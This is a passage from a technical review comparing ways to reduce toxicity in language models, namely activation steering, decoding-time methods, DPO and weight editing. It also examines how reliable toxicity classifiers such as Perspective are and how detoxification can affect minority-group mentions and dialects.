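| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| CLABS (both) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

CLABS removed twice as much toxicity as steering randomly chosen tokens at the same budget, and it did less damage. Most of the improvement came from reacting to the current token. The running average added 0.03, and both scores had a standard deviation of 0.02.

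To measure side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues steered the same model with the toxicity vector while it answered 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judges and compared each answer with the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answer more often.

| Method | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 |
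|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| CFP, half | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| CLABS, half | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 23.5 | 0.90 | 42.4% | 46.3% |

Steering every token raised perplexity by 79%, while steering half of them with CLABS raised it by 4%. Perplexity rose similarly in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.4 without steering to 36.9 with every token steered and 22.3 with CLABS. When the researchers steered toward fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect by steering about half the tokens. They don't report this percentage for toxicity.

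The AlpacaEval result may make the gates look better than they are. Eshraghi and colleagues checked that each method steered the intended share of tokens on the toxicity and emotion prompts, but they report no such check for AlpacaEval. Harmless answers probably trigger CFP and CLABS less often than toxic text does. Unless the researchers recalibrated the gates for these instructions, CFP and CLABS may have steered far fewer than half the tokens. Steering fewer tokens would be useful in practice, but it would make the comparison with random steering unfair.

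The prompt in the last row was revised several times. It described the model as "safety-first", listed four strict rules and told it to redirect offensive text toward something constructive. It left fluency almost unchanged, but both judges preferred the model's answers without it. CFP and CLABS also lowered toxicity more than the prompt did, except when they could steer only a very small share of tokens. In one example, the prompted model still continued a profane complaint about gamers with a swearword. The Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B models used here are base models, so the prompt might work considerably better on an assistant model.

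## Comparison with decoding-time methods, fine-tuning and weight editing

Most papers on toxicity vectors compare them with two decoding-time methods, DExperts and GeDi, and some also compare them with two kinds of fine-tuning, DAPT and DPO. The results differ widely. For example, DExperts raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 11% in one study and by 210% in another.

### DExperts and GeDi

DExperts, a method from 2021, runs three models at every step. Besides the base model, there is an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. DExperts combines their logits for each token:

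$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z$ is the base model's logit, $z^{+}$ the expert's and $z^{-}$ the anti-expert's. A token's logit rises if the expert gives it a higher logit than the anti-expert does. In the earlier example, the base model gave "smart" a logit of 2 and "stupid" a logit of 1. Suppose the expert gives them 2 and 0.5 and the anti-expert gives both 1.5. With $\alpha$ = 1, "smart" rises to 2.5 and "stupid" falls to 0, so "smart" becomes about 12 times as probable as "stupid", up from 2.7 times.

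Subtracting a vector just before the output matrix gives each token a nearly fixed penalty, whereas the correction in DExperts depends on the context because both extra models take the preceding text as input. After "there are no", both models may assign a high probability to "stupid questions", and the penalty on "stupid" would then be small.

GeDi, also from 2021, needs only one extra model, which can be smaller than the base model. It learns to write text under a label, toxic or non-toxic. For each candidate token $k$, GeDi uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text would be to carry the non-toxic label if $k$ came next. In simplified form, with both labels equally likely beforehand:

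$$p'_k \propto p_k\, P(\text{non} \mid x, k)^{\omega}, \qquad P(\text{non} \mid x, k) = \frac{P(x, k \mid \text{non})}{P(x, k \mid \text{non}) + P(x, k \mid \text{tox})}$$

Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well, and the small model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.01 under the non-toxic label and 0.09 under the toxic one. The estimated probability that the text is non-toxic with "stupid" added is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so with $\omega$ = 1 GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for "stupid" by 0.1 before rescaling.

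### DAPT and DPO

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the model's pretraining using only non-toxic web text, so it doesn't directly train the model to avoid toxic text.

DPO does show the model what to avoid. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y^{+}$ and a rejected one $y^{-}$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}))\big), \qquad r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

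where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. At the start the two models are identical, so both $r$ values are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the $r$ values become 0.69 and −0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

The methods have different requirements, shown here for GPT-2 Large:

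| Method | Data | What needs training | Models in use during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Toxic and non-toxic text | Two extra models | Three, with 2,322 million parameters in total |
| GeDi | Text with toxicity labels | One smaller model | Two, with 1,129 million parameters |
| DAPT | Non-toxic text | The model itself | One, with 774 million parameters |
| DPO | Pairs of preferred and rejected texts | The model itself | One |
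| Toxification reversal | Two prefixes | Nothing | One, with two passes per token |
| DeStein | 20 pairs of toxic and polite texts | Only linear probes | One |

The data for DPO can be cheap. Yang and colleagues used 24,576 pairs that a language model had generated from Wikipedia prompts.

### Three tests of GPT-2 Large

The table gives toxicity and perplexity from three papers. Toxicity is the expected maximum over 25 continuations in the first two columns and the average score of a single continuation in the third. The first column covers non-toxic prompts only.

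| Method | Leong and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.457 / 11.3 | 0.557 / 27.3 | 0.415 / 18.8 |
| DExperts | 0.292 / 12.6 | 0.270 / 74.4 | 0.149 / 58.2 |
| GeDi | 0.387 / 38.2 | 0.416 / 67.6 | – |
| DAPT | 0.331 / 19.7 | 0.378 / 46.9 | – |
| Toxification reversal | 0.329 / 13.1 | 0.360 / 40.7 | – |
| DeStein | – | 0.203 / 37.8 | – |
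| Single probe vector | – | – | 0.224 / 20.1 |
| DAPI | – | – | 0.089 / 18.8 |

DExperts raised perplexity by 11%, 173% and 210% in the three tests. In the first, its output was less toxic and slightly more fluent than that of toxification reversal. In the second, its output was more toxic and less fluent than that of DeStein, the method the paper introduced, but less toxic than that of toxification reversal. In the third, its output was more toxic and less fluent than that of DAPI, again the paper's own method, but less toxic than that of the single probe vector.

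The 210% figure measures something different from the other two. Cho and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which contain almost nothing to detoxify, but DExperts still adjusts the logits at every token. The result shows that DExperts interferes with harmless text. It doesn't show that its continuations of toxic prompts were disfluent, and those continuations were at least no more repetitive than the unmodified model's.

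The gap between 11% and 173% is harder to explain, since both papers measured the perplexity of continuations. The choice of prompts isn't the reason, because Li and colleagues found that DExperts raised perplexity by 169% on non-toxic prompts alone. Both papers probably used the same scoring model, since Leong and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and Li and colleagues used "a slightly larger model from the same family".

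DAPT provides a useful check because it has no strength setting, and both papers followed the same recipe for it. On non-toxic prompts, the two studies agree closely about DAPT and disagree about DExperts:

| Study | DAPT: toxicity | DAPT: perplexity | DExperts: toxicity | DExperts: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | −28% | +75% | −36% | +11% |
| Li and colleagues | −29% | +72% | −50% | +169% |

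If the toxicity scorer or the perplexity calculation were responsible, DAPT's results should differ as well. More likely, Li and colleagues ran DExperts at a higher strength, which would explain both the lower toxicity and the higher perplexity. Neither paper gives the value of $\alpha$ in its description of the method. The way perplexity was averaged could also contribute. Three continuations with perplexities of 10, 10 and 100 have a mean of 40, but averaging their log-probabilities first gives about 22. A method that occasionally produces a very odd sentence therefore looks much worse when perplexities are averaged directly.

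A fourth test adds to the suspicion that results for DExperts depend on how researchers run it. Saglam and Kalogerias used the same 1,199 challenging prompts and toxicity scorer as Cho and colleagues. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to always picking the most likely token, as Cho and colleagues did. Yet DExperts lowered average toxicity by only 7% in this test, compared with 64% in Cho and colleagues' test. Perplexity rose by 1%.

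The toxicity scores may also understate the toxicity of text from DExperts and GeDi. Leong and colleagues checked outputs by hand and found that their classifier more often mistook toxic text for harmless text when it came from these two methods. They suspect that the extra models these methods use learned patterns similar to the classifier's. Their human raters, unlike the classifier, slightly favored toxification reversal over DExperts on toxicity.

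Some conclusions hold despite these problems. DAPT removes less toxicity than a well-tuned decoding-time method or DeStein, and raises perplexity by about three quarters. DeStein left less toxicity than DExperts in the two tests that included both methods. It is unclear whether vector subtraction also produces more fluent text than DExperts, because none of these tests compared the two at equal toxicity.

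### A decoding-time method at several strengths

Saglam and Kalogerias ran another decoding-time method, RAD, at several strengths, so it can be compared with the vector methods on GPT-2 Large at roughly equal toxicity. RAD trains a small reward model to score candidate tokens and adds each score, multiplied by $\beta$, to the token's logit. The table gives expected maximum toxicity and perplexity.

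| Method | Challenging prompts | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 / 4.13 | 0.179 / 3.36 | 0.059 / 4.80 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.334 / 6.63 | 0.110 / 4.74 | 0.040 / 7.62 |
| DeStein | 0.116 / 8.72 | 0.055 / 5.77 | 0.020 / 7.22 |
| RAD, $\beta$ = 50 | 0.209 / 5.50 | 0.117 / 3.51 | 0.035 / 4.83 |
| RAD, $\beta$ = 100 | 0.134 / 7.21 | 0.089 / 3.98 | 0.031 / 5.17 |

RAD had lower toxicity and perplexity than toxification reversal on all three datasets, though on AttaQ only at strengths above 50. DeStein did better than RAD at very low toxicity. To reach a toxicity of 0.057 on AttaQ, RAD needed $\beta$ = 300, which gave a perplexity of 10.22, while DeStein reached 0.055 with a perplexity of 5.77. On BOLD, RAD did not get below 0.031 at any strength. These results come from one small model at a low temperature, but they are better evidence than a comparison at a single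 arbitrary strength.

### Running time

Precomputed vectors have a clearer advantage in speed. Li and colleagues timed GPT-2 Large on one graphics card as it generated 20 tokens for each of 100 prompts.

| Method | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.1 s | – |
| DeStein | 7.0 s | 14% |
| Toxification reversal | 10.6 s | 73% |
| DExperts | 21.2 s | 246% |

DExperts runs three models of equal size, so an increase of at least 200% is to be expected. Leong and colleagues measured a much smaller gap between the two slower methods when they processed one prompt at a time. DExperts took 943 milliseconds per sample and toxification reversal took 828. The ratio therefore depends on the hardware and software, though the methods ranked in the same order.

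Fine-tuning does not increase running time, because it leaves the model's size and structure unchanged. However, a developer has to repeat the training for every new model. DeStein also needs new text pairs for each model, but it does not train a language model.

### Fine-tuning and steering on Llama 2 13B

Li and colleagues also compared DeStein with DAPT on Llama 2 13B. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two narrow matrices to add to it:

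$$W' = W + BA$$

A square matrix in this model has 5,120 rows and columns, or about 26 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, LoRA trains 81,920 numbers instead.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.543 | 56% | 17.0 | 55.7% |
| DAPT with LoRA | 0.473 | 44% | 20.4 | 53.0% |
| DeStein | 0.353 | 19% | 20.3 | 53.0% |

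This comparison is easier to interpret than those on GPT-2 because DeStein and DAPT had almost the same effect on perplexity and MMLU accuracy. DeStein reduced expected maximum toxicity by 35% and DAPT by 13%. The accuracy losses differed slightly by subject, with DeStein retaining more accuracy in the humanities (51.1% compared with 49.3%) and DAPT retaining more in the social sciences (61.2% compared with 59.8%).

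The result applies to one model and a mild form of fine-tuning, and it provides little evidence about DPO. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DPO removed more toxicity than subtracting a single vector did, at roughly equal perplexity.

### What DPO changes inside the model

If DPO worked by switching off a few toxic components, subtracting the right vector should reproduce its effect. Yang and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they found the 256 feed-forward vectors most similar to a toxicity probe. They then used activation patching to set the coefficients of these vectors in the original model to their average values in the DPO model, leaving everything else unchanged.

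The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts. The last column is an editing method described below.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic vectors patched | One probe vector subtracted | DPO | Distributed editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
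| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

Patching the toxic vectors reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the effect came from small changes elsewhere. DPO shifted the coefficients of feed-forward vectors throughout the network, by an average of between 0.7% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. Only 52% to 58% of these shifts reduced toxicity as the probe measures it, and the rest increased it, so DPO's benefit was the net reduction.

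Even a feed-forward vector that points away from toxic text can contribute to toxicity, because its coefficient can be negative. For example, a vector with a dot product of −2 with the toxicity direction and a coefficient of −0.1 contributes +0.2. Raising the coefficient to −0.05 halves that contribution. Small negative coefficients are common in these models, and in GPT-2 Medium about 87% of the coefficients are negative.

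Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful shifts into four groups by whether the vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient is positive or negative. Patching all four groups together lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This is consistent with their account, because the patch leaves out the shifts that worked against DPO.

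They then imitated DPO without training. The edit changes the coefficients of 55% of the feed-forward vectors by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. In the notation used earlier, where $c_i$ is a coefficient, $f_i$ a feed-forward vector and $w$ the toxicity direction, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta m = -0.01 \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(f_i \cdot w)\,|c_i|\, f_i$$

Taking the dot product with $w$ gives

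$$\Delta m \cdot w = -0.01 \sum_i |c_i|\,|f_i \cdot w|$$

Every term acts in the same direction, so thousands of tiny changes add up. The edit matched DPO on toxicity in Llama and left less toxicity than DPO in the other three models, with almost no rise in perplexity. But it reduced F1, which measures overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, by 5% to 13%, while DPO changed F1 by no more than about 2%.

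DPO's changes are spread widely, but a vector might still imitate them. All feed-forward vectors write to the same residual stream, so their changes at any one token and layer add up to a single vector. The formula above is therefore also a form of steering, but its vector depends on the coefficients $c_i$, which change with the text, whereas ordinary steering subtracts the same vector everywhere.

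The results for one fixed vector fit this explanation. Subtracting it achieved between 50% (Mistral) and 94% (Gemma) of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but raised perplexity more. The paper reports the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the differences look small. In ordinary perplexity terms, the fixed vector raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 148% in Gemma and 60% in Mistral, compared with 72% and 28% for DPO. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, since Yang and colleagues subtracted the vector only at the last layer.

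### Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

Steering has to change the activations again for every token. A weight edit makes a similar change once and saves the result. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, introduced GLOSS, which removes several toxicity directions from the feed-forward weights. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and $W$ is the matrix that produces a layer's feed-forward output, the edit is

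$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^{\top}$$

For any input $c$ to that matrix, $W'c = (I - P)(Wc)$. Editing the weights therefore has the same effect as projecting the matrix's output at every token. GLOSS also has the same weakness as projection, because it sets the component along each direction to zero, which is an arbitrary value. The attention heads keep their weights, so they can still add components along the toxic directions.

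ProFS, an earlier weight-editing method, finds a separate toxic subspace for each layer. Duan and colleagues argue that using separate subspaces removes noise along with toxicity. They compared 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences in a small Qwen3 model and looked up the words that each layer's main direction promotes. At layers 21 and 22 these were swearwords, but at the last layer they included "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic".

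GLOSS takes the main directions of difference in each layer and finds the vocabulary tokens that each one promotes most. It scores each direction by the share of these tokens that appear on a list of offensive words. It then pools the directions from all layers, keeps those whose scores are well above average, combines them with principal component analysis and removes the resulting subspace from the feed-forward weights.

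The table gives average Detoxify scores on RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.392 / 11.3 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.275 / 10.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.292 / 9.9 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.291 / 15.2 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |

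GLOSS lowered toxicity by 43% to 54% and raised perplexity by 5% to 15%. It beat ProFS on both measures in every model, though the difference in toxicity was tiny in Gemma. Removing a random subspace of the same size hardly changed toxicity but still raised perplexity, so the choice of directions matters. The choice of layers also matters, since in Qwen3 14B editing the earliest layers badly damaged fluency, while starting the edits at a layer between 8 and 16 preserved it.

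GLOSS's advantage over DPO is less certain. Duan and colleagues trained DPO on 2,000 pairs, less than a tenth as many as Yang and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the Detoxify score by 36% in the GLOSS experiments and by 51% in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The 51% reduction is larger than the one GLOSS achieved. Having Qwen3 8B examine its own output gave a score of 0.243, about as good as the score with GLOSS.

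Duan and colleagues did not include any vector-subtraction method, so their results don't show whether editing the weights works better than steering. An edited model is easier to distribute because it runs at normal speed in ordinary software. But a user can't adjust the edit's strength afterwards or limit it to toxic passages the way gated steering methods do.

### Adjusting the input embeddings

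TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias released in February 2026, changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Without editing the weights or the later activations, it searches for a small change to the embeddings that makes the continuation less toxic according to an external scorer.

The search needs to know which direction lowers the score, but a service such as Perspective returns only a number. TIDE estimates the gradient by trial. It adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings $X$, generates a continuation for each noisy version and compares the scores:

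$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

$\Phi$ is the toxicity score of the continuation, $\mu$ scales the noise, and $N$ is the number of trials, which is 8 for GPT-2 Large. Suppose the embedding were a single number, its continuation scored 0.8, and $\mu$ = 0.1. If noise of +1 lowers the score to 0.7 and noise of −0.5 raises it to 0.85, the two terms are −1 and −0.25. Their average, −0.625, is the estimated gradient, so TIDE increases the number.

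After each step, TIDE generates a new continuation and stops once the score is below 0.5. It also limits how far the embeddings can move from their original direction. In every test, the tokens nearest to the changed embeddings were still those of the original prompt.

On the challenging prompts, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.156, with a perplexity of 5.53. It beat toxification reversal on both measures. DeStein had lower toxicity (0.116) but higher perplexity (8.72). On AttaQ, TIDE and toxification reversal had nearly the same toxicity (0.108 and 0.110), but TIDE had lower perplexity (3.44 versus 4.74).

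With TIDE, 0.3% of the challenging prompts still led to a toxic continuation, compared with 6.2% with DeStein. But TIDE keeps searching until Perspective scores a continuation below 0.5, and the test uses the same Perspective threshold to decide which continuations are toxic. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same continuations with Detoxify, TIDE's lead over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 25% to 6% on GPT-2 Large. They did not report Detoxify scores for DeStein or toxification reversal.

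The search is also slow. TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and 9.0 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while RAD took 0.6 and 1.0 seconds. Each step generates nine continuations, and GPT-2 Large needed about three steps per challenging prompt. With the same computation, a user could sample nearly 30 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keep the least toxic one. The experiments don't include this simpler alternative, so it is unclear how much the gradient estimate contributes.

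## Whether lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text

Nearly all the toxicity results above are scores from automatic classifiers, and most of those classifiers are either run by Jigsaw or trained on the large collections of labelled comments it published. Jigsaw runs Perspective, which *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) describes as a classifier trained on the Jigsaw corpus. Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, and toxic-bert was also trained on Jigsaw comments. A paper that scores its output with Detoxify instead of Perspective is therefore still using largely the same idea of toxicity.

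Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The service was free and fast and accepted raw text. After RealToxicityPrompts adopted it, researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became a standard without adequate validation. For example, Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but in one experiment people spent less time on social media when researchers hid toxic posts from them. Annotators were also instructed to label a comment toxic if it met either condition, while the definition requires both.

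### Changes to Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without numbering the versions, and told users it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
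|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop by these counts, though the paper reports 49%. The average prompt score fell by 34%, from 0.29 to 0.19. Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. For example, "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" went from 0.84 to 0.11, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained compound swearwords that the older version had missed.

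The updates also changed how well detoxification methods appeared to work. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of UDDIA, a decoding-time method from 2022, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text was the same. That drop is three quarters as large as the one Leong and colleagues achieved with toxification reversal on non-toxic prompts. The shift also differed between methods, so relative to the others, UDDIA now looked more toxic than when its developers published it, and DAPT looked less toxic.

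Rescoring also changed how models ranked. Of the 37 models scored over about six months on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, 24 changed rank for the share of toxic output, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

A less visible problem arises when researchers score new continuations but keep the 2020 prompt labels. Nearly half of the "toxic" prompts would no longer count as toxic if rescored, so the test is easier than it appears. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' toxicity on toxic prompts went up.

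Comparisons are safest when one team scores all the methods at about the same time. Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored every competing method for this reason. When a table copies older results from another paper, the differences in score may come from different versions of Perspective as much as from the methods.

### What the closure leaves behind

After December 31, 2026, researchers won't be able to score new text with Perspective or check old scores. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

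The archive can't score the continuations of a new steering method. Researchers could in principle use it to train an imitation of Perspective, as Leong and colleagues did with their own scores. The imitation would be a fixed scorer, but it would preserve Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers whose version is on record.

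They find no available replacement for Perspective that has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change while its model name stays the same, much as Perspective did. Llama Guard and similar open models let the user write the definition of harmful text, so two studies may use the same model with different definitions.

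Hartmann and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should own and govern the tools their results depend on. They propose a permanent working group under three scholarly associations and ask Jigsaw to release its old models and annotation guidelines. Theirs is a position paper, and they don't test a replacement for Perspective. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors could be worse.

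### Circular scoring

A toxicity direction fitted on Jigsaw comments may mainly remove what a Jigsaw-trained classifier detects. If both capture swearwords but not contempt, subtracting the direction might turn "you damn idiots ruin everything" into "people like you ruin everything". The score would fall sharply although the hostility remained. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the direction and the classifier would still miss the same kinds of hostility.

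Many of the experiments above have some form of this problem. Cho and colleagues fitted DAPI's vectors on Jigsaw comments and scored the results with Perspective. Li and colleagues used Perspective both to choose DeStein's toxic examples and to evaluate its output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* selects attention heads using 200 toxic Jigsaw comments from Wikipedia and scores the edited model with toxic-bert. Activation Addition is less prone to it, since its "Love" and "Hate" prompts don't come from a toxicity dataset.

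Some results depend heavily on the scorer. TIDE's lead over RAD was much smaller when Detoxify scored the text, and FGDILP's large improvement on Llama 2 7B mostly disappeared with Llama Guard, which also takes the question as input.

Fine-tuning studies have a similar problem. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) scores output from fine-tuned versions of GPT-Neo 2.7B with four classifiers, one of which had served as the reward during training. Three of the competing training methods were indistinguishable under the two Jigsaw-trained classifiers, which had no role in training. Here the Jigsaw classifiers were the more independent ones, so a classifier's independence depends on how researchers built the method it evaluates.

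Human ratings are the best evidence that the reductions are not just circular. In the *CausalDetox* evaluation of Llama 3 8B, steering PNS-selected heads lowered human-rated toxicity by 23%, close to the 23% to 28% drop in the Detoxify score. The raters were two of the paper's authors, and their instructions covered dehumanizing and demeaning language as well as slurs and threats, so the ratings measured more than swearing. Cho and colleagues' four raters also judged DAPI's text less toxic more often than any competing method's.

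Using several classifiers also gives some reassurance. *One Vector or Many?* still found at least part of the token-level map's advantage when it scored the text with other classifiers.

Evidence from weight editing supports the same conclusion. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) compares a safety classifier with two human annotators on replies from Qwen2-7B. After an edit to make the English replies safer, the number the classifier labeled unsafe fell from 84 to 7, and the number the annotators labeled unsafe fell from 88 to 3. The classifier and the annotators agreed on at least 95% of replies. But the researchers chose Qwen2-7B because its text degenerated least after editing, so agreement may be lower for models that the edit damages more.

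Automatic scores are also less reliable outside English. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tests scorers on polite rewrites of toxic text in nine languages. Its toxicity classifier outperformed every language-model judge only in Chinese, and it correlated poorly with human ratings in the other languages.

### False alarms after detoxification

Even an independent scorer becomes less informative as toxic text becomes rarer. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They removed toxic documents from the model's training data, filtered its output, and used PPLM, an older method that adjusts activations with gradients from a toxicity classifier. Combining all three methods lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%.

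At least three annotators then rated each of 300 samples per setting. Their ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too. But after strong detoxification, the annotators rated most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 as not toxic.

Arithmetic explains part of this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were perfectly accurate for that collection, the probability that a text with score $s$ is toxic in a collection with a toxic share $\pi$ would be

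$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If half the texts in a collection were toxic, a text scoring 0.75 would have a 75% probability of being toxic. That probability would be only 11% if 4% of the texts were toxic and 3% if 1% were, assuming that toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores in every collection. So when a model has almost stopped producing toxic text, a further drop in its toxicity score may come mostly from removing harmless text that the scorer misjudges.

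### Mentions of minority groups

Welbl and colleagues found that many of the texts wrongly scored as toxic contained the names of groups. They trained one version of their model only on documents with a Perspective score of at most 0.05. Of its continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A method could keep lowering the score by making the model avoid such words.

Subtracting toxicity vectors may also make harmless mentions of some groups less likely. The vocabulary tokens closest to DAPI's identity-hate vector are "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are mostly ordinary names for groups, not slurs. DAPI subtracts its vectors at the last layer, where this acts much like a soft blocklist, so it probably makes these names less likely whatever the sentence says about the people.

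Suppose the dot product between the identity vector and the output vector for "lesbians" is 0.1. At a steering strength of 17, the word's logit falls by 1.7, which multiplies its probability by about 0.18 before rescaling. DAPI uses the identity vector only when it matches the text better than the other four, but a friendly sentence about a gay couple might meet that condition too.

DAPI's large reduction in toxicity scores on identity-attack prompts could come partly from the model mentioning identity groups less often, since Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's biases could lead to unfair classifications, but they don't report how often the steered model mentions these groups in harmless text.

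Research on older detoxification methods suggests that they can make a model worse at predicting harmless text, especially text that mentions minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, using Jigsaw's Civil Comments as training data, and then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups.

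Xu and colleagues also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on the African American English versions. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times higher. They blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, the names of these groups become associated with toxicity. Xu and colleagues expected other methods for controlling a model's output to have the same problem.

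Welbl and colleagues found similar effects from filtering the training data. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions for it worsened the most afterward.

The scorer can also exaggerate differences between dialects. For 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% in White-aligned English, the most strongly filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Human annotators found no clear difference in toxicity between the two.

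Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of toxicity-vector subtraction. The closest work, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), uses activation steering to reduce six models' bias against the dialect, and lowers their perplexity on it by 3.5% to 13.3%. This suggests that steering can affect how well a model handles a dialect. Subtracting a toxicity vector that also carried features of African American English could therefore make a model handle the dialect worse. Researchers could test this by measuring perplexity on matched tweets at several steering strengths.

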